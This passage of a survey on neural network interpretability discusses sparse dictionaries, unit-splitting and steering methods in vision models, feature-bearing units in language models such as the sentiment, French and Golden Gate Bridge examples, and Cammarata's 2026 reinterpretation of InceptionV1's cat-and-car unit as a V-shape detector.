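In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied the method to the early layers where the Circuits researchers had done the most work. Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet photograph, favoring positions with large activations, and trained dictionaries two to eight times as large as the groups of units they described. To avoid judging a direction by its strongest examples alone, Gorton looked at photographs from ten equal intervals across its range of activation.

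The ten known curve detectors in layer 3b leave gaps between their preferred orientations. Some of the learned directions matched known detectors, and others filled some of these gaps. Gorton confirmed this with drawings of curves at different angles and radii, the same test that Cammarata and colleagues had used on units. This is the best evidence in the study because the dictionary was not trained on the drawings.

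Another unit in layer 3b responds to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side. The dictionary separated it into one direction for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur. An uninterpretable unit in an earlier layer contributes to several directions, including ones for changes in brightness and for colour contrast.

The clearest test of a mixed unit was number 359 in layer 3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. Two of its three main directions each responded to one orientation, and the third, like the unit itself, responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a fault of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a higher λ. In these, the double-curve direction activated more weakly and the two single-curve directions more strongly. One would expect this if the double curve was an error, but it also means that the evidence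 for separate features depends on a setting the researcher chose.

Gorton described the study as a very early report of examples, without a systematic count. The dictionaries for layers 3a and 3b also covered only one branch (a group of units with the same filter size) of each layer. Gorton later trained dictionaries on whole layers and found many directions that seemed to span branches, which the first dictionaries could not have found.

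Later studies moved from InceptionV1 to vision transformers. According to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), sparse autoencoders have recovered object parts, textures and other attributes in vision models. Properly testing whether a feature represents such an attribute often requires pairs of images that differ only in that attribute, and these are hard to obtain. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used the idea that features are sparse, nearly perpendicular directions as a working baseline for studying DINOv2, not as an established fact.

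### Separating a mixed unit by its inputs

A dictionary replaces a layer's activations with an approximation, which may make the network perform worse. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) proposed splitting each unit into several subunits that sum exactly to the original.

Suppose a unit receives input from a snout unit with a weight of 2, a string unit with a weight of 2 and an edge unit with a weight of 1. In a photograph of a dog, the three input units have activations of 5, 0 and 2, so they contribute 10, 0 and 2, for a total of 12. In a photograph of a violin, they contribute 0, 10 and 2. DUNE collects the cases in which the unit is most active, computes the contributions in each and groups the cases where they are similar. It then divides the unit's weights between subunits, one for each group. The dog subunit gets the snout weight and half the edge weight, and the violin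 subunit gets the string weight and the other half. For the dog photograph, the subunits have values of 11 and 1, which add up to the original 12.

Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with other methods on the last layer of a DINOv2 model. "Coherence" measures the similarity among the images that most activate a unit or direction, and "prediction" measures how well one concept predicts the unit or direction's activation across the whole image set. Higher is better for both. The last column gives the model's ImageNet accuracy when it uses the rebuilt activations.

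| | Coherence | Prediction | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3 |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3 |
| TopK autoencoder | 47.6 | 26.7 | 82.2 |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3 |

Some dictionaries were clearly easier to interpret than the units, but two of the autoencoders had less coherent images than the units they were meant to improve on. The measures also gave different rankings. When language models judged the images instead, an older technique called Semi-NMF came first and DUNE second.

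DUNE assumes that different units in the previous layer activate a unit for different concepts, which is not always true. InceptionV1's unit for dogs' heads receives input through separate routes for heads facing left and heads facing right, so a method of this kind might split the unit even though both routes detect dogs' heads. Two groups of inputs therefore do not prove that a unit detects two unrelated things. DUNE also treats each unit separately, so subunits of different units may duplicate one another.

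### Asking a language model what a direction looks like

Dictionaries contain thousands of directions, too many for people to describe by hand. Researchers usually automate the task by giving a language model the photographs that most activate a direction and asking it what they have in common. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) intervened on the direction instead.

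Researchers worked with Gemma 3 and InternVL3, two models in which a vision network passes its activations to a language model. They trained dictionaries of 8,192 directions on the vision networks. To explain a direction, they put in a blank white image, added a multiple of the direction to the activations at every position (a method called steering), and prompted the language model to describe the image. Because the image is blank, any informative description has to come from the direction.

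To test the descriptions, the researchers had an image generator draw each one, then measured how often the drawing activated the direction more than a random photograph did. A useless description would score 50 per cent. For Gemma 3, descriptions produced by steering scored 67.5 per cent. Descriptions based on photographs, with a heat map showing where the direction was active, scored 79.1 per cent, and combining the two methods raised the score to 83.8 per cent. Random directions of the same length scored much lower than learned ones, so the descriptions were not simply guesses.

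Steering was therefore weaker on its own, but it could avoid the common mistake of naming something that only appears alongside the feature. For one feature, the top photographs led to the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering led to a description of thin, intertwined branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined 300 directions on which the methods differed most. For Gemma 3, descriptions based on photographs with heat maps wrongly named an animal instead of the background in 125 of them. When the researchers hid everything except the active patches, the number fell to 23.

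Steering shows how later parts of the model use a direction, whereas top photographs show what activates it. Bağcı and colleagues applied steering to the practical task of stopping a model from mentioning a cake when describing a photograph. At several levels of removal, suppressing DUNE's subunits kept more of the other things in the description than suppressing the original units or dictionary directions did.

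### Dictionaries that change with the settings

If a dictionary lists the features a network actually has, retraining the dictionary should produce the same list. Bağcı and colleagues trained each autoencoder three times on the same data with different random starting weights, matched the directions across runs, and measured how similar they were. The best autoencoder, a version designed for stability, reached 86.9 per cent similarity. DUNE reached 91.7 per cent, but its test was easier because it has no random starting weights. An individual direction may therefore depend on the autoencoder's training run as well as on the network.

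A larger dictionary can also split one feature into several. Suppose pointed ears cause activations of (10, 2, 0) in three units and floppy ears cause (10, 0, 2). A small dictionary might have a single ear direction that rebuilds both as (10, 1, 1), with a squared error of 2 for each. A larger one can give each kind of ear its own direction and rebuild both exactly, with almost the same penalty. Neither dictionary is wrong, so counting the entries can't establish how many features a network has, or whether "ear" is one of them.

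A dictionary may also be unnecessary for many practical purposes. Someone who knows which concept to look for can collect labelled examples and train a linear probe, which finds the weighted sum of activations that best separates images with the concept from images without it. In language models, such probes have often done better than sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. The main advantage of a dictionary is that it can suggest concepts nobody thought to label.

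Baker's *ESSI* (2026) describes a method for image generators that starts from a named object and searches for the smallest set of dictionary directions with which a probe reaches 95 per cent of the accuracy it has with the whole dictionary. The set can contain up to 64 directions, so the method does not assume that an object such as a bird has a single one. To decide how strongly to suppress these directions, Baker trained a second probe on the original activations, because that probe could still detect the object through directions outside the set.

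### Concepts that need several dimensions

A layer's activity along a single direction is one number, which is not enough to capture some concepts, such as the orientation of a curve. A layer could store an angle θ in two dimensions, as (cos θ, sin θ), so that all the orientations form a circle. The direction at 0 degrees then gives 0.87 for a curve turned 30 degrees either clockwise or anticlockwise, so telling the two apart takes a second dimension.

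*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the AI interpretability company Goodfire, replaced single directions with blocks of several. Its block-sparse featurizer limits how many blocks are active but not how many directions are active within a block. Each direction in a block has an amount, and the block's strength is the square root of the sum of the squared amounts. A block with amounts of 3 and 4 has strength 5, as does one with −3 and 4, but the difference between them can represent different versions of the same concept.

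The researchers first tested this on artificial data made by adding together points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres. Three versions of the method recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53 per cent for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The data exactly fitted the new method's assumptions, so a large advantage was likely. Goodfire has reported that several ordinary dictionary directions can together reconstruct a curved shape that none of them covers alone, so the shape is still there but hard to find.

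In a photograph of a rabbit, one direction in an ordinary autoencoder was active on the ears and another on the face. The new method also put ears and face in separate blocks, but different positions within each block corresponded to different places on the animal. In the face block, the nose and the eyes occupied different regions. If this is typical, a network may represent an eye as a place within "face" rather than as a separate feature, and a search for an eye unit or an eye direction would find only part of the structure. But the rabbit is only one example, and the coloured maps do not show that the network uses these positions.

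In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun measured how many dimensions each concept used in a dictionary of 32,000 concepts learned from DINOv3. Each concept had up to 16 dimensions available, but most effectively used two to four. They do not regard this as a final answer, because any such method is a hypothesis about how activations are structured, and a method that allows several dimensions is more likely to find them. They also have some causal evidence from the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, where moving within one concept's block of dimensions produced pretzels with different twists and knots.

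In InceptionV1, the method represented curve orientation as a continuous range within a single block. The known curve detectors and Gorton's additional directions each responded to part of that range, so the "missing" detectors may be further samples from one continuous feature rather than separate features. The block also contained a component that peaked twice per full turn, at 0 and 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues say this explains why the responses of some families of curve units repeat every 180 degrees.

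Such a unit could look polysemantic because it responds to curves that bend in opposite directions, even though it represents one regular property of orientation. Unit 359, which Gorton's dictionaries separated into two curve detectors, might be another example if its two preferred orientations are half a turn apart. Measuring its response to drawings of curves at every angle would help to test this. Peaks at unrelated angles would suggest that the unit mixes two features.

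## 2017 to 2026: the same search in language models

A language model is a network that predicts text, usually one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. To predict how a product review continues, it helps to know whether the writer liked the product. The training text has no labels for most concepts that would help with prediction, just as ImageNet has no labels for ears. Researchers have therefore looked for units that respond to such concepts, but some methods that work for images fail for text.

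### What changes when the input is text

Activation maximisation relies on small changes, such as raising a pixel's brightness from 100 to 101. Text can't be changed this gradually, because no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". A program can follow the gradient in the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, but the result usually doesn't correspond to any text. Trying every text is impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) proposes a text counterpart of feature visualisation and describes earlier work that looked for a theme among artificial phrases. Most studies use real texts instead.

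The units are also in a different kind of network. Most recent language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers called the residual stream at each token's position. Every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, an MLP layer computes

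a = σ(W₁h + b₁)

new h = h + W₂a + b₂.

Here h is the residual stream, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are constants. σ is the ReLU or a similar function and acts on each number separately. The numbers in a are the activations of the layer's units.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) explain why these units are better candidates for features than the individual numbers in h. The ReLU in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks made features more likely to line up with units, and σ probably has the same effect here. The numbers in h don't pass through such a function, so a single one is no more likely to represent a feature than a random direction, apart from possible quirks of training.

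### A unit for sentiment

The best-known unit in a language model comes from a different design, a recurrent network, which reads text in order and updates its 4,096 units after every byte (roughly, every character). In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained the network for a month to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They gave it no labels showing whether a review was positive.

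The researchers then ran labelled reviews through the network and trained a classifier on weighted sums of its units. A penalty on the size of the weights favoured classifiers that used few units, and one unit stood out. On IMDB film reviews, its activations formed two separate humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A single cut-off on this unit classified 92.30 per cent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Using all 4,096 units raised accuracy only to 92.88 per cent.

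Radford and colleagues also fixed the sentiment unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated new reviews. The reviews were positive at +1 and mostly negative at −1, though some of the negative ones included positive sentences. This test resembles switching on door units in an image generator, and it provides better causal evidence for the sentiment unit than exists for most named units in vision networks.

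The network was unusually likely to develop a unit dedicated to sentiment because it learned only from reviews, which the researchers had chosen to resemble their tests. A model that learns from all kinds of text is much less likely to develop one.

### One unit, three themes

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer that learned from books and Wikipedia. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT for *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). The model's last layer summarises each sentence in 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a unit. The published sentences that most strongly activated unit 221 shared a clear theme within each collection, but the theme differed between collections.

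| Collection | Theme of the published sentences |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | The meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | Events, with the date at the start of the sentence |
| Novels | Someone taking an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat |

To find out how common this was, two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They didn't know whether the sentences in a set had strongly activated a unit or direction, or had been chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for single units, 82 per cent of those for random directions and 14 per cent of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

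Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion mainly to two properties of BERT. It gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the ten sentences that score highest in any direction tend to resemble each other. It also places each collection in its own region of the 768-dimensional space, so the highest-scoring Quora questions have little in common with the highest-scoring lines from novels. Some units were consistently related to particular words. In 23 to 30 per cent of unit-word pairs within a single collection, the word became steadily more or less common as the unit's activation rose. Only 7.4 per cent of pairs showed a steady trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

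The result for random directions seems to support Szegedy and colleagues, who had argued that single units in vision networks are no more meaningful than random mixtures. But the study is weak evidence about MLP units, because the 768 numbers belong to the residual stream, where there is little reason to expect single numbers to be more meaningful than mixtures. The study's advice to test a description on several collections applies to any unit, including those that researchers named from ImageNet photographs alone.

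*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that units that promote one particular next token may escape the illusion, because they should behave consistently in any context. It accepts that the illusion could still occur if a unit's highest activations came from only one kind of text, but the strongest examples for the units in that study came from at least two.

### A unit for French and units for word fragments

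Gurnee and colleagues studied MLP units directly in seven models from the open Pythia series, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They collected labelled text for more than 100 features, such as the language of a passage or the tense of a verb. For each feature, they trained linear probes limited to k units. With k = 1, the probe uses the single unit that best predicts the label.

Some of the clearest units, mostly in the middle layers, responded to the kind of text rather than to particular words. One was active on French. Another, in a model with a billion weights, was active on the word "return" in the programming language Go but not in others that use it.

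The researchers then set such units to zero and measured the loss on different kinds of text. Removing one unit raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 MLP units, but by only 0.2 per cent in the largest, which has about 524,000. The loss on other kinds of text was almost unchanged. As with the bed unit in the MIT group's scene network, an average over all text would have hidden most of the damage. The result for the largest model also suggests that a unit can detect French well even if the model hardly depends on it.

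Even these units did not match their features exactly. The French unit also responded to French names in other languages, and many of the code units were inactive in comments. Gurnee and colleagues thought each unit responded to a single feature, but they could not rule out that some also responded to something very rare.

A unit could also score highly for detecting one subject while often responding to another. One unit distinguished the titles of scientific papers from other text almost perfectly, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare in the comparison text to affect the score. Researchers found another unit by searching for the names of hockey players. It looked specific to them because the search used a list of athletes' names, but it responded to Canadian subjects more generally.

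Units in the early layers were much more mixed. A model receives "social security" as two tokens, although the phrase means something different from its parts, so an early layer has to recognise the combination. Gurnee and colleagues searched for units that responded to 21 such phrases but not to either word in other combinations. Many units seemed to do this almost perfectly, but when the researchers ran more text through the model, the same units also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly were German words beginning with "Schönhe", so the usual list of top examples would have missed nearly all its other responses.

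A model can still recognise a phrase by combining several mixed units. Suppose three units each have an activation of 3 for "social security". Each also responds to many other phrases, with activations of up to 5, but no other phrase activates more than one of the three. No single unit can identify "social security", because other phrases activate it more strongly, but the sum of the three is 9 for "social security" and at most 5 for anything else. Gurnee and colleagues found three real units whose sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from the other word combinations they observed. They believed this was the first example of superposition across units in a real language model.

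Two-word phrases are well suited to sharing units because only one can end at a given token. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks also tended to let features interfere if those features never occurred together. But French applies to every token in a passage and can accompany almost any subject, so interference would do more harm. This may be why French has its own unit.

### GPT-4 describes 307,200 units

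Labelled text can only reveal features that someone has thought to label. Cammarata, who had worked on the curve detectors, had the idea of asking a language model to describe units instead. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe every MLP unit in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) summarise the method's four steps in *Automated Interpretability*.

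1. Run 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and select the 20 that activate the unit most.
2. Show GPT-4 these texts with the unit's activation for each token, and ask for a short description.
3. Give GPT-4 only the description and some text, and have it predict the activation for each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes one of the descriptions: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

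A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations. If the real activations for four tokens are 0, 8, 0 and 2 and the predictions are 0, 10, 0 and 0, the correlation is 0.97, even though the predictions leave out the weaker response. Because most units are rarely active, the team often scored descriptions on a mixture of random texts and texts that strongly activated the unit.

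OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 units, or about 0.3 per cent, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and acknowledged that the "vast majority" scored poorly. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147, and scores were generally lower in later layers and in larger models. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, so some of the low scores reflect GPT-4's limits. Others may come from mixed units that no short description could fit.

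To test the second possibility, the team searched for directions that were easier to describe. Their program started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to fit the predicted activations, and repeated these steps. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, which shows that the layer has directions with short, accurate descriptions. But the program adjusted the directions to raise the score, so comparing them with units is uneven. The model also may not use these directions for anything in particular.

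Even the highest-scoring descriptions were unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 units whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. They had another language model list words and phrases that fitted each description, and put these into sentences. Only 64 per cent of them activated the unit. For example, one sentence about Thursday did not activate a unit described as responding to days of the week. The researchers also searched a large body of text for words and phrases that activated each unit, and only 50 per cent of those fitted its description.

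A description can score well and still be wrong because the score uses only ten texts, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues consider a unit that is active only for "2000" but is described as "years 2000 and 2001". All five strong examples contain "2000", so they fit the description. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts contains it and exposes the error is about 0.5 per cent. Testing the unit directly on "2001" would expose the error.

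The same study tested whether the model used the units as described. For example, as GPT-2 XL completed "The year after 2023 is", the researchers replaced the activation of a supposed year unit with its value for another input and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the units had the causal effects their descriptions implied. However, if the model spreads a year over many units, changing one might have no visible effect even if that unit contributes.

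### The Golden Gate Bridge in several languages

Anthropic's researchers began studying directions instead of single units because so many units responded to unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 units. One unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion of the layer's activations and focused on one dictionary of 4,096 directions. They argued that a typical direction was interpretable. Several directions affected the output in specific ways and did not correspond to any unit.

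Bricken and colleagues had first tried to train models without superposition by allowing very few units, in the extreme case only one, to be active at once, but the units were still mixed. They explain this with an example in which a model has one unit that is either on or off, and there are four equally common subjects, A to D, each followed by a different token.

- If the unit is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82.
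- If the unit is on for A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. The loss is ln 2, or 0.69.

Training therefore favors the mixed unit. There is no superposition, because the model doesn't store A and B separately. Another explanation for mixed units is that a unit that separates the inputs into two useful groups works better than one that detects a single subject.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million directions on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The alternatives to each direction were therefore other directions rather than units. One direction was most active for references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, and to photographs of the bridge, although the researchers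 had trained the dictionary only on text. When they held the direction at ten times its maximum activation, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge.

Claude's representation of the bridge is similar to the Spider-Man unit in CLIP, except that it is a direction rather than a unit. Another direction responded to errors in computer code. It was active for a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme and for division by zero, but not for the same misspelling in an English sentence. Strengthening it on correct code made the model write a false error message. Misspellings and division by zero have little in common on the surface, so the theme they share only becomes clear from tests on several kinds of input.

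The researchers picked these directions because they were easy to interpret. In a wider automated comparison, randomly chosen directions were also more interpretable on average than single units. But the dictionaries were incomplete, accounting for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent of the directions were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

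Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well about 1,000 activating texts fitted each of their chosen descriptions. Texts with strong activations fitted very well, while weaker activations of the Golden Gate Bridge direction came from texts about other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that naming the direction after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because most of the texts that activate it are not about the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the strongest activations influence the model's behaviour most. Researchers had the same disagreement about curve detectors, which looked more specific when activations were weighted by their size.

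### Transformers with eight active units per layer

In 2025, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles several languages, plans rhymes and combines facts in several steps. The circuits it traced consisted of learned features rather than the model's own units. *J-Space* (2026) cites the paper as one of many recent attempts to read a model's internal reasoning.

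In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) instead trained a model whose own units were meant to be easy to interpret. They trained the five-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 units, but at every token the layer keeps only the 8 highest activations and sets the others to zero.

GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each of 100 random units, based on the unit's strongest examples. It then used the description to predict which of 20 new texts activated the unit. The dense models in the table have the same number of layers and were trained on the same text, but have no limit on active units.

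| Model | Units per layer | Correct (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model | 8,192 | 86.6 |
| Dense model with the same number of units | 8,192 | 66.7 |
| Dense model with the same loss | 1,024 | 60.5 |

With the same correction for guessing as in the forced-choice tests, 86.6 per cent corresponds to knowing the answer in 73 per cent of cases, and 60.5 per cent to knowing it in 21 per cent. The sparse model needed eight times as many units as the dense one to reach the same loss, which would be a considerable drawback in a large model.

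This appears to contradict Bricken and colleagues, who had found mixed units even with extreme sparsity. The larger number of units, 8,192, may reduce the need to combine subjects in one unit. The test may also miss some mixing because it samples texts in proportion to how strongly they activate the unit, so a weak response to a second subject would rarely appear.

Korznikov and colleagues also traced circuits made of single units. One test sentence was about a hungry boy called Jack who went looking for something to eat, and it stopped just before "eat". The model gave that word a probability of 0.98. It kept 95 per cent of that probability with only 11 MLP units left on, and 20 per cent with only those 11 turned off. The circuit included units for individual words such as "something", a unit for hunger and units that promoted verbs. Forcing the hunger unit to a strongly negative value made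 "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. The researchers repeated the search for 15 other sentences. For 14 of them, a circuit of at most 50 units kept 95 per cent of the probability, with a median of 12 units.

Because this model's active units are known, researchers can also use it to test whether sparse autoencoders find the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues gave an autoencoder the correct number of directions and the correct number of active ones. On average, the best match for each unit's true output direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.465, out of a possible 1. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the output, reached 0.709. Both results come from one layer of a very small model, but they give reason to doubt that a dictionary direction is exactly what the original network uses, even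 when its examples have a clear theme.

The researchers then trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one. Each dense unit mixed about 150 of the sparse units, which shows how compression can produce mixed units.

### Directions for words the model could say

In July 2026, Gurnee and others at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which names directions by their effect on the output instead of by the texts that activate them. Its Jacobian lens estimates how a small change to the residual stream h in a middle layer would affect the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. The estimate is an average over 1,000 prompts and forms a table of numbers, J. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens computes

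score for each token = W × J × h,

where W is the table the model uses to turn its final residual stream into scores for possible next tokens. Every token in the vocabulary therefore has its own direction in h, and the highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of what the model is representing at that point.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" in the middle layers, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. When the input was an image of a face, the lens showed that the model had recognised the image as a face. With these directions suppressed, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. This suggests that the model uses the directions, but because the test suppressed a set of them together, it doesn't establish what each one contributes.

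The paper compares this set of directions to the "global workspace" from a theory of consciousness in which a small part of the brain's information is available for report and reasoning. Anthropic invited comments from Dehaene and Naccache, who had helped develop the theory. They wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) and say that the research team revised the paper partly in response to their questions.

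The lens has the advantage that its descriptions of concepts don't depend on a few extreme examples. But it can only find concepts that have a single token of their own. A direction for fur on one side of a boundary, like the one Gorton found in InceptionV1, would probably have no such token. The lens's output is also mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the model, and the paper reports that most of the model's features lie outside the set of directions the lens uses.

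### Which findings carry over from images

Like vision networks, language models develop units for things that no label mentioned, such as sentiment and French. Removing such a unit can hurt the model's performance most on the matching kind of text. Language models also have units that respond to unrelated subjects, but this mixing is heaviest in different layers than in vision networks. In InceptionV1, the early layers contain some of the clearest units, such as the curve detectors, and mixed units caused researchers more trouble in later layers. In the Pythia models, the early layers are especially mixed, perhaps because there are far more short phrases to recognise than simple shapes.

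Language models have only a loose counterpart to the way InceptionV1 assembles a dog's head from eyes, fur and a snout. Their early layers combine tokens into phrases, and the circuit for "eat" combines words with a character's hunger. The text studies have not found anything like InceptionV1's mirrored circuits for heads facing left and right.

The largest gap is in testing what units respond to. Text has no well-established equivalent of an optimised image, and changing one property of a text at a time is harder than redrawing a curve at a new angle. Researchers can still write test sentences, as they did with the misspelled variable, but they have not done so systematically for most mixed units. Without such tests, phrases that seem unrelated may share a property that researchers have overlooked, just as cats and cars may share the V shape that Cammarata proposed in October 2026 for the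 cat-and-car unit.

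## October 2026: the cat-and-car unit explained by a shared shape

Unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In 2020 a group that included Nick Cammarata presented it as a mixture of unrelated things. On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the group had misread it. In the essay, which he calls informal and a working hypothesis, he also claims that most of the apparent mixing in vision and language models has causes other than superposition, and that researchers can therefore study units directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder.

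### A V shape in cats, cars and pool tables

The new reading began without an experiment, according to Cammarata's account, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata opened a grid of cat and car images that he had seen hundreds of times, and for the first time spent a few seconds wondering what one thing they might all show. He concluded that "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron".

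According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle both have this shape. The unit also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds V-shaped flames and fox faces. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes the unit as detecting pointy objects and lists a dobermann's face and a snail's shell among the things that don't activate it.

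The pool table and the flames are stronger evidence for a shared shape than the nose of a bullet train, because they lack cat and car features such as whiskers and headlights. The train's nose is the front of a shiny vehicle and might activate a car detector. The lack of response to a snail's shell and a dobermann fits both accounts, since a unit that detected cats or cars wouldn't respond to them either. The shared-shape account also needs a definition of the V. A dobermann's long, narrow face could count as a V, and if the unit doesn't respond to many other V shapes, "V-shape neuron" is a poor description of it.

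Round shapes reportedly suppress the unit. The ReLU stops activations from falling below zero, so a circle on its own gives 0 whether it suppresses the unit or has no effect. Suppression is visible in the weighted sum before the ReLU, or when a circle appears with a V. For example, if the V adds 10 and the circle subtracts 6, the activation is 4. Suppression by circles would support the V-shape explanation. Since cats' eyes and many headlights are round, a detector for cats or cars would have little reason to respond less to a picture containing a circle.

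The V shape alone does not explain the older evidence, in which images optimised for the unit contained whiskers, furry legs and the chrome of a car. A unit could respond to both the shape and those details. Suppose a V adds 6 to the activation, and whiskers and chrome add 2 each. A cat's face and a car's front would each score 8, and the corner of a pool table would score 6. A unit that truly mixed cats and cars might also give 8 for each, but 0 for the pool table. The photographs that activate the unit most strongly and the images optimised for it would look much the same in both cases.

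Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to HeadTopics, the revised essay says that the unit does detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature underlying both. This version fits the optimised images better than the original. It is also closer to the 2020 account, because both sides now accept that details specific to cats and to cars activate the unit. They still disagree about why one unit responds to both.

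The passages thezvi quotes also include a more general claim that more than a hundred units in InceptionV1 detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. When a unit puzzles him, Cammarata tries to describe it without using groups of nouns, which is sensible for a network whose labels are all nouns. Network Dissection could match a unit only to concepts on its list, so it would have named a pose unit after whichever object most often appeared in that pose. The AlexNet filter that responded to wheels, legs and paws might be a unit of this kind.

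### The car circuit and the last layer

The 2020 essay's second argument for mixtures was the circuit in which a clean car detector connects strongly to supposed dog units. If the network were storing "car" across those units, some later unit should recover it from their combined activity, but Cammarata says that nothing in the network does. He and Olah found the circuit in 2019, and he has never seen another like it and knows of no other published example.

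The pose units suggest a different reading of the circuit, in which the supposed dog units partly detect a pose that dogs and cars share. That would explain their strong connections from a car detector. Even if this circuit is not an example of superposition, superposition could still occur elsewhere. For instance, nobody has proposed a shared theme for the phrases that Gurnee and colleagues found sharing early units in the Pythia language models.

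Cammarata's experiments on the last layer of InceptionV1 are a more substantial argument. Almost none of that layer's units were easy to interpret in the original network. He retrained the network with later improvements meant to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's units were then easily interpretable. If a shortage of units had forced the original network to mix subjects, the retrained network should have mixed them too, since it had no more units. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader units, such as one for all kinds of car, while the larger ones had several units for particular cars instead.

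These results fit an earlier finding that some toy networks became monosemantic when researchers changed only how training started and proceeded. They fit less well with the forced-choice tests by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which people found the most recent designs slightly harder to interpret than InceptionV1. Those tests covered units from many layers and counted correct answers by people who had never seen the network before. "Easily interpretable" is a judgement, and Colin and colleagues found that people's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding.

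### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata thinks a unit usually starts by detecting one thing and branches into related ones as training continues, a process he calls recursive generalisation. In his example, a unit in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

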